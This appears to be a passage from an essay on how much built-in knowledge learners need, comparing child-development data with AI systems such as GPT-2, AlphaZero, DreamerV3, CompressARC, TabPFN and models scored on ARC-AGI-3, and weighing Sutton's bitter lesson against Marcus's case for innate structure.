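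The same model did poorly on basic facts about the world. On a test of physical, spatial and social relations, where guessing scores 50%, it scored about 55% with 10 million words and 58% with 100 million. A three-year-old knows many such facts, but a child sees and handles things as well as hearing about them. Adding pictures has not solved the problem so far, since no entry in the 2024 category for text and images beat the organisers' baseline models.

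Training on a small data set can also take a lot of computation. The organisers found that models trained with more computing power tended to do better, and some early winners had trained on the same text hundreds of times. For the third round, in 2025, they limited competitors to ten passes through the text.

Other researchers use recordings from cameras that young children wear on their heads. In 2024, Wai Keen Vong and co-authors trained a network on 61 hours of video from one child, recorded between the ages of 6 and 25 months. The network learned to match frames with the words people were saying at the time. Given a word and four frames of the child's surroundings, it picked the matching frame 62% of the time. CLIP, a model trained on 400 million captioned images, scored 67% on the same test. But when the pictures showed new examples of the objects on a plain background, Vong's network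 scored only about 35%, compared with 25% for guessing.

Emin Orhan and Brenden Lake trained networks on up to 200 hours of such video, without any words. Their best networks reached about 70% of the performance of a strong network trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of over a million photographs. The larger BabyView collection contains 868 hours of video from many children. Networks trained on it improved with more data but still performed poorly compared with networks trained on carefully selected images.

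A two-year-old has been awake for about 8,000 hours, so even the largest of these collections falls well short of one child's experience. The child also chooses what to look at, picks things up, and gets answers from other people. The networks' failures could therefore be due to missing data, missing interaction or a missing prior. Their successes are easier to interpret, because each one shows that an ability that seemed to require specific built-in knowledge can be learned without it. So far these abilities include much of grammar, the meanings of some common nouns, and recognising an object from a new angle.

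### Priors in Bayesian models of the mind

Psychologists often model the mind as a Bayesian learner. Colombo (2017), in *Bayesian cognitive science, predictive brains, and the nativism debate*, argues that we can't infer how much knowledge is built into the mind from the priors in these models, because a Bayesian model can describe the mind as either nativists or empiricists see it. Both sides agree that people have some innate structure. Nativists think it includes many mechanisms or bodies of knowledge for particular subjects, such as faces or grammar, while empiricists think it consists of a few general-purpose ways of learning.

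Colombo's main example is the assumption that light comes from above, which people use to tell bumps from dents and which appears as a prior in models of adult vision. Chickens raised in cages lit from below still behaved as if light came from above, which suggests that the assumption could be innate. But people may well learn it from a world where light usually does come from above. In people, the assumption becomes stronger during childhood and is easy to change. In one experiment, adults touched shapes that appeared to be lit from the side, and afterwards the direction of light they assumed had shifted towards that side. Even barely visible shadows can override the assumption.

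A learner that uses Bayes' rule can still have innate knowledge about a particular subject. The rule determines how the learner should change its beliefs, but not which beliefs and hypotheses it starts with. So the fact that Bayes' rule is a general-purpose way of learning doesn't show that empiricists are right.

The evidence supports the view that newborns have built-in expectations, but the best-supported ones are general: objects continue to exist, things change gradually, and faces are worth looking at. Each of these might take few bits to specify. Adults learn most of what they know about particular things from experience, and general algorithms have begun to learn some of it from about as much data as a child gets. But no one has measured how many bits it would take to describe a newborn's prior, and the genome has room for millions of bits that these experiments would not have detected.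 Current models match children on only a few tasks, so they have not yet shown that a child could do without those bits.

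## What do artificial learning systems show about built-in priors?

Engineers can examine the program that an artificial learner starts from and count its bits, whereas no one can determine a newborn's prior from the genome. They can also remove a piece of built-in knowledge, retrain the system and measure how much worse it does.

### The training program and the trained model

GPT-2 is a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. Its largest version has about 1.5 billion adjustable numbers, called weights. In 2024 the programmer Andrej Karpathy published llm.c, which trains the same kind of network without other machine-learning software. The simplest version of llm.c has about 1,000 lines of code. The table uses assumed values of 40 characters per line and 16 bits per weight.

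| Part of GPT-2 | Approximate size in bits |
|---|---|
| Training program, after compression | 80,000 |
| Training program, as written | 320,000 |
| List of the word fragments it reads and writes | 3.6 million |
| Trained weights | 25 billion |
| Training text | 320 billion |

The training program is about 80,000 times smaller than the trained weights. If ordinary compression shrinks it to a quarter of its length, the program fits within the 100,000-bit limit suggested earlier for a short prior. A few dozen lines of code can rebuild the list of word fragments from the training text by repeatedly joining the most common pair of neighbouring symbols, so the list need not count as built-in knowledge of English. The initial weights are random numbers that a generator can reproduce from a short seed, so they add almost nothing to the length of the initial algorithm.

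In later models, the number of weights has grown far more than the complexity of the design. Meta's Llama 3.1, from 2024, has up to 405 billion weights, or about 6.5 trillion bits, but its architecture differs from GPT-2's only in some details. Much of the extra code distributes the computation across thousands of processors.

The dispute about informed priors concerns the training program, because that is the initial algorithm. After training, the weights act as a highly informed prior for each new task. Given three customer complaints, each labeled with the right department, a trained language model will usually sort a fourth correctly, whereas the same network with random weights would first have to learn English.

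Language models are therefore good evidence that a short program can become a broadly capable system if it gets enough text, but poor evidence that it could do so without human help. People wrote the text, and it records what they and earlier generations found out. OpenAI's researchers also chose the text with some care, taking web pages that Reddit users had linked to and approved of.

### Learning without human examples

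AlphaZero, which David Silver and colleagues at DeepMind introduced in 2017, learned chess, shogi and Go without seeing any human games. Its neural network takes a position and estimates how promising each move is and who will probably win. A tree search uses these estimates to explore the most promising continuations and choose a move. AlphaZero trains by playing against itself and adjusting the network so that its estimates better match the search's choices and the result of the game. In chess, it overtook Stockfish, one of the best programs of the time, after about four hours of training on thousands of specialised processors. In a 1,000-game match against Stockfish, AlphaZero won 155 games and lost six.

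AlphaZero still needed the rules, because its search uses them to work out what position each move leads to. MuZero, published by Julian Schrittwieser and co-authors in 2020, instead learns to predict the rewards, the good moves and the likely winner several moves ahead, without predicting the whole board. It matched AlphaZero at all three board games and set a new record on 57 Atari video games.

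DreamerV3, which Danijar Hafner and co-authors described in *Nature* in 2025, learned more than 150 tasks with one set of settings. The tasks included Atari games, controlling simulated robots and finding diamonds in the video game Minecraft. Earlier algorithms usually needed an expert to adjust them for each new kind of task. DreamerV3 learns in three steps, which it repeats throughout training:

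1. It compresses each observation into a short code and learns to predict the next code and the reward from the action it takes.
2. It uses these predictions to imagine what would happen over the next 15 steps under its current way of acting.
3. It adjusts its way of acting to get more reward in the imagined sequences.

Much of Hafner's work went into keeping learning stable when rewards are tiny in one task and huge in another. DreamerV3 did better than specialised methods in many kinds of task and was the first algorithm to find diamonds in Minecraft without human examples or a hand-designed series of easier tasks.

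| System | Experience | Knowledge still built in |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 44 million games of chess | The rules, tree search, the layout of the board, the typical number of legal moves |
| MuZero | Millions of board games, or 20 billion frames for each Atari game | Tree search, the legal moves in the current position, the layout of the board or screen |
| DreamerV3 | 100 million steps of Minecraft | Network layers suited to images, how far ahead to value rewards, a reward for each of 12 stages on the way to a diamond, simplified controls for crafting |

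Most of this knowledge takes few bits to describe. In the early 1980s, David Horne fitted most of the rules of chess and a weak computer player into 672 bytes of memory, about 5,400 bits. AlphaZero's initial program did not include the fact that a queen is worth more than a knight.

But these systems need a great deal of experience to make up for how little they know at the start. Someone who played ten games of chess a day for 50 years would play about 180,000, and AlphaZero played 240 times as many. The 12 rewards in Minecraft also give the learner a lot of information, because they turn a long search for one rare object into a series of shorter searches, like the steps of a staircase function.

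### A learning rule found by machine search

People designed the learning rules in all three systems. In a 2025 *Nature* paper, Junhyuk Oh and co-authors used a computer search to find one instead. A second neural network takes in an agent's actions and the rewards that followed, and produces targets that the agent's network is updated towards. Some of the agent's outputs have no fixed meaning at first, so the search can find new quantities for agents to predict. Many agents learn in many environments at once, and the search adjusts the second network to increase their rewards.

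The learning rule found using 57 Atari games outperformed every human-designed rule on those games. It also outperformed several leading algorithms on sets of games that weren't used to find it, so it can't consist mainly of facts about Atari. Searching with more varied environments produced a better rule.

This search plays the part that evolution plays for animals. A hand-written learning rule takes a few lines of mathematics, while the rule found by the search is a neural network with many weights. Installing that network in a new agent makes the agent's initial algorithm longer, and much of the extra length is knowledge of how to learn. A designer could instead start from the search program and the environments, which have a much shorter description, and repeat the whole search.

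### Puzzles without pretraining

All these learners had plenty of data, but the puzzles of ARC-AGI-1 provide very little. The AI researcher François Chollet published them in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids that follow a hidden rule, such as "extend the green line until it meets the red one", and the solver has to apply the rule to a new grid. Chollet based the puzzles on ideas from the theory of core knowledge, including objects, goals, counting and simple geometry.

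*ARC-AGI Without Pretraining* (Liao and Gu, 2025) presents CompressARC, a network with only 76,000 weights that starts from random values for every puzzle and trains on that puzzle alone. It looks for a short description of the puzzle's grids without constraining what the missing grid contains. If the shortest description captures the puzzle's rule, it should also produce the correct missing grid.

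A search through all short programs would take far too long, so CompressARC considers only descriptions built around a network that turns random numbers into coloured grids. Each description specifies how the numbers differ from pure noise and how to correct the network's output where it doesn't match the known grids. Gradient descent reduces the estimated combined length of these two parts. In one puzzle, the solver has to colour boxes according to which side of the grid they are on. By the end of training, only four of the 18 available blocks of numbers carried any information, and these encoded where the dividing lines were and which colour went with which direction.

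CompressARC solved 20% of the public evaluation puzzles, taking about 20 minutes for each. An ordinary image network with the same data solved 0.75%. CompressARC ran on a single consumer graphics card, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the report on the competition that awarded it third prize for papers.

But the network's design contains strong assumptions about the puzzles. Liao and Gu made it treat a puzzle the same way if someone rotates it, flips it, swaps its colours or reorders its examples. They also gave it operations for shifting a grid by one pixel and for carrying a value along a row or column. CompressARC never trains on the practice puzzles, but Liao and Gu used them to improve the design, so some knowledge of ARC reached the system through its designers. They report that it can extend a pattern over short distances but not long ones, and they attribute this to the layers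 they gave it.

Hand-written knowledge can achieve similar results without a neural network. Liao and Gu list an earlier program that solved 40% of a private set of puzzles by trying out combinations of rules, with no training. On the harder puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, Case and Danger report a score of 13.33% on the public set in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*. Their program evolves short descriptions of each puzzle, using hand-made detectors for core-knowledge patterns, and takes 30 seconds of processor time per puzzle. With so little data, knowing which symmetries and operations to expect helps a great deal. Each of these expectations is general, though, and takes only a few lines of code.

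### The prior of an untrained network

A neural network computes some function even before training, so choosing its weights at random defines a prior over functions. Chris Mingard and co-authors measured this prior in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2025), using rules that turn seven input bits into one output bit. Simple rules came up repeatedly in random networks, even though there are 2^128 possible rules, or about 3 × 10^38. If all were equally likely, a billion random networks would almost certainly compute a billion different rules. The researchers measured a rule's simplicity by how well a compression method related to LZ77 could shrink its truth table.

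The preference for simple rules has to be strong to be useful. The number of possible rules roughly doubles with each extra bit of description length, so a prior must at least halve the probability of each rule per extra bit, or the complicated rules will together outweigh the simple ones. Mingard and co-authors found that ordinary networks have a preference of about this strength. They could weaken it by making the random weights larger, which makes a network's output change erratically with small changes in its input. The same network with the same training method then generalised worse when the true rule was simple. They concluded that networks succeed because this preference matches the structure in real data.

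An untrained network therefore comes close to being an uninformed prior that works, because its description is short and it gives simple rules reasonable weight. But "simple" has a special meaning for networks. Joe Carlsmith, in a report on deceptive AI, distinguishes the length of the code needed to rewrite a network's algorithm from the number of weights the network uses to carry it out, and the two can be very different. Joar Skalse, who worked with Mingard on earlier studies, gives the example of copying a string of bits. Any programmer can do this in one line, but it is very hard for an ordinary fully connected network to learn. Nothing built into the network makes it treat position 40 like position 39, so it has to learn each position separately.

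Skalse also points out that different architectures generalise in noticeably different ways. The choice of architecture is part of the prior, so a designer who chooses layers suited to images builds in a fact about images. The experiments with seven input bits can't show how much such choices matter for a large language model.

### Priors supplied as synthetic data

A designer can also write the prior as a program that generates imaginary data, and train a network on that data before the network sees any real data. This directly tests whether a short prior can yield a fast learner. The designer can measure the prior's length by counting the program's bits. Training rewards the network for good average predictions across the imaginary cases, which pushes it towards the Bayesian predictions for that prior. If a network trained with a short program then learns real tasks quickly, the short prior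 was enough for those tasks.

TabPFN applies this method to tables, such as a hospital's records of patients' ages, test results and diagnoses. Noah Hollmann and co-authors described its second version in *Nature* in 2025. Their generator draws a random network of causes and effects, with simpler networks more likely, and uses it to fill a table. They trained TabPFN on about 130 million such tables. Given a real table in which only some rows have answers, TabPFN predicts the missing answers in one go, without changing its weights. On tables with up to 10,000 rows, it did better in 2.8 seconds than a combination of the strongest earlier methods did after four hours of tuning.

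TabPFN has millions of weights, but none contains information from a real table. In principle, anyone with the generator, the training program and the random seed could recompute them. Like the table of prime factors, the weights store the results of a long computation. Some knowledge entered through the generator, since Hollmann and co-authors had to decide what kinds of causes and effects are common. Some of these researchers later found that further training on real tables improved the predictions, so the synthetic prior leaves something out.

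Jordi Grau-Moya and co-authors tried a much more general prior in *Learning Universal Predictors* (2024). They generated random programs in a very small programming language and trained networks to predict the programs' outputs. A large enough network, trained perfectly, would approach Solomonoff's method of prediction. Larger networks did come closer to it, and they could also predict some kinds of sequence they had not trained on. If one-way functions exist, no fast network can succeed completely with such a broad prior. The test sequences were artificial, so the experiment doesn't establish how much such a prior would help with text or video.

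In a 2025 *Nature Communications* paper, Tom McCoy and Tom Griffiths applied the method to language. They started from an earlier Bayesian model whose prior favours languages with short descriptions built from a few basic operations. That model can learn a simple artificial language from a handful of examples, but searching through the many possible descriptions can take days. McCoy and Griffiths drew 25,000 artificial languages from a similar prior and trained a network to learn each one quickly. The network then learned new artificial languages from about as few examples as the Bayesian model, usually within seconds or minutes. After further training on several million words of English spoken to children, it predicted such speech slightly better than the same network trained from random initial weights.

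The gain in English was small, and it matters less as the data grow, as one would expect of a head start worth a fixed number of bits. Tables and short formal languages are also much narrower than the world an agent has to act in. Nobody has yet trained a broadly capable agent entirely on the output of a short generator.

The pretrained networks in these experiments start their real tasks with prepared weights, and such weights could contain an entire learning algorithm. Emmanuel Abbe and Colin Sandon published a proof in 2020 that gradient descent, given a network with suitable initial weights, can learn in polynomial time any class of rules that some polynomial-time algorithm can learn from examples. They arrange the weights so that the network works as a computer, with the gradient updates writing to its memory. For example, a network with Gaussian elimination built into its initial weights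 could learn parity rules on 100 bits.

A system that uses gradient descent on a neural network doesn't necessarily start with a short algorithm, because its initial weights might hold a long list of facts or another algorithm that does all the learning. Random weights can't contain facts or algorithms supplied by a designer, so experiments that start from them are the clearest evidence about short initial algorithms.

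### Learning unfamiliar games

ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark that the ARC Prize Foundation launched in March 2026, tests how quickly an agent learns in an environment it has never seen. The agent gets a grid of 64 by 64 coloured squares and a list of possible actions, but no rules or stated goal. Zeng, Wang and colleagues explain in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* that the score depends on how many actions the agent needs compared with people who are new to the game. An agent gets 100% only if it completes every level at least as efficiently as the human baseline. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, from September 2026, humans can solve all the environments, and the games assume only core knowledge.

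The best verified score rose from 0.51% in March to 7.78% in July. The table gives later scores from ARC Prize and from Hamza Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026), an article on results that the foundation released on 4 December. A harness is the software that connects a model to the game. The Standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it saves. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's earlier reasoning and condenses long histories.

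| Model | Reported | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | December 2026 | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | December 2026 | 81.2% | Not given |
| Gemini 4 Argon | December 2026 | 49.8% | 97.5% |

The gap between the last two columns comes mainly from memory. OpenAI found in July that the same two features tripled the scores of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 (*How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark*, 2026). In one game, leading models could not get past the first level on the official harness, while GPT-5.6 with the two features solved all six levels. A model may therefore score low on the Standard harness as much because it loses its notes as because it learns slowly.

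Zeng and colleagues went further and designed a harness in which the model writes the rules of the game as a program, checks the program against everything that has happened, and uses it to plan. GPT-5.6 scored 13.33% on the public games without this harness and 95.35% with it. ARC Prize has not verified the higher score, which was helped by a second attempt at the games that went badly. The harness contains no facts about particular games. It adds a general procedure for testing hypotheses, which a short program can describe. GPT-6 Astra did something similar without the harness. ARC Prize observed that it wrote down the mechanics of a game as logical rules and made up its own shorthand for planning.

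These scores come from trained agents, whose weights contain an enormous amount of knowledge. A learner that starts from nothing, such as DreamerV3, may need millions of steps to learn a single game. The results therefore support the view that an informed prior makes learning fast, as the experiments with the altered video game did for people. But the agents acquired their knowledge through training, so a program with little built in can evidently become an agent that learns new games in fewer actions than most people need.

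The games may be more familiar to the systems than they appear. ARC Prize keeps some hidden so that nobody can memorise them, but developers can study the public games and train on similar ones, and the companies do not publish their training data. The games are also small and follow fixed rules. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports ARC Prize's own warning that a perfect score would not amount to general intelligence, because the open-ended real world is much more complicated.

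### Sutton's bitter lesson and Marcus's case for innate structure

Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, argued in his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson* that researchers should stop building their own knowledge into AI systems. In chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision, they had repeatedly tried to program in expert knowledge. This helped at first, but general methods that could use more computing power eventually performed better. Sutton thought the contents of the mind were too complex to write down, and wanted researchers to build in only the methods of search and learning that can discover them.

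The psychologist Gary Marcus had argued the opposite in *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence* (2018). He pointed out that AlphaZero did not learn everything from scratch, since people had built in tree search and a network suited to boards. Search made a large difference to its predecessor, AlphaGo Zero, which had an Elo rating of 5,185 with search and 3,055 with its network alone. By the usual formula, the network alone would win about one game in 200,000 against the full system. Marcus proposed ten things that an AI might need from the start, including representations of objects, sets and places, operations on variables, and a notion of cause.

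Image recognition offers a fair test because researchers can compare networks with more and less built-in knowledge. Convolutional networks assume more about images than vision transformers do, for example that an object looks the same wherever it appears. In 2020, Alexey Dosovitskiy and co-authors trained both kinds on about a million images, and the transformers did slightly worse. With up to 300 million images, the transformers overtook the convolutional networks. The built-in knowledge helped when data were scarce, as Marcus would expect, but became unnecessary when data were plentiful, which supports Sutton.

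Zvi Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* quotes Anthropic's recent claim that its general model Claude Fable 5.2 controlled a simulated two-armed robot better than most AI systems built specifically for robots. An Anthropic employee commented that robotics "will fall to the bitter lesson too". Anthropic is describing its own product, and the test was in simulation. If the result holds up, it is evidence against the need for hand-built knowledge of robots, though Fable had already learned a great deal about the world before it controlled the robot.

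In a 2019 objection to Sutton's essay, the roboticist Rodney Brooks argued that people still supply knowledge, now by designing architectures and collecting data. Convolutional layers and the symmetries in CompressARC are good examples of such design. But these designs mostly encode general properties of images and grids, and the methods Sutton himself would build in are similarly general.

Measured by description length, Sutton and Marcus are much closer than they sound. Even if each of Marcus's ten items took 10,000 bits to specify, all ten would fit within 100,000 bits, and an agent that started with them would still have an uninformed prior. They disagree about whether a learner can acquire such structure from a reasonable amount of data and computation. GPT-6 Astra suggests that it can, since it was trained on large amounts of data and produced logical rules for unfamiliar games, which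 are the kind of symbolic description Marcus considers essential. However, OpenAI has not published enough about Astra's design and training to show how much help its engineers gave it.

Sutton doubts that language models are a clear example of his lesson. In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he said that they use a great deal of computing power but also a great deal of human knowledge, and that he expects systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them. AlphaZero, MuZero and DreamerV3 are such systems. They learned in games and simulations, where an agent can practise millions of times and start again after a fatal mistake.
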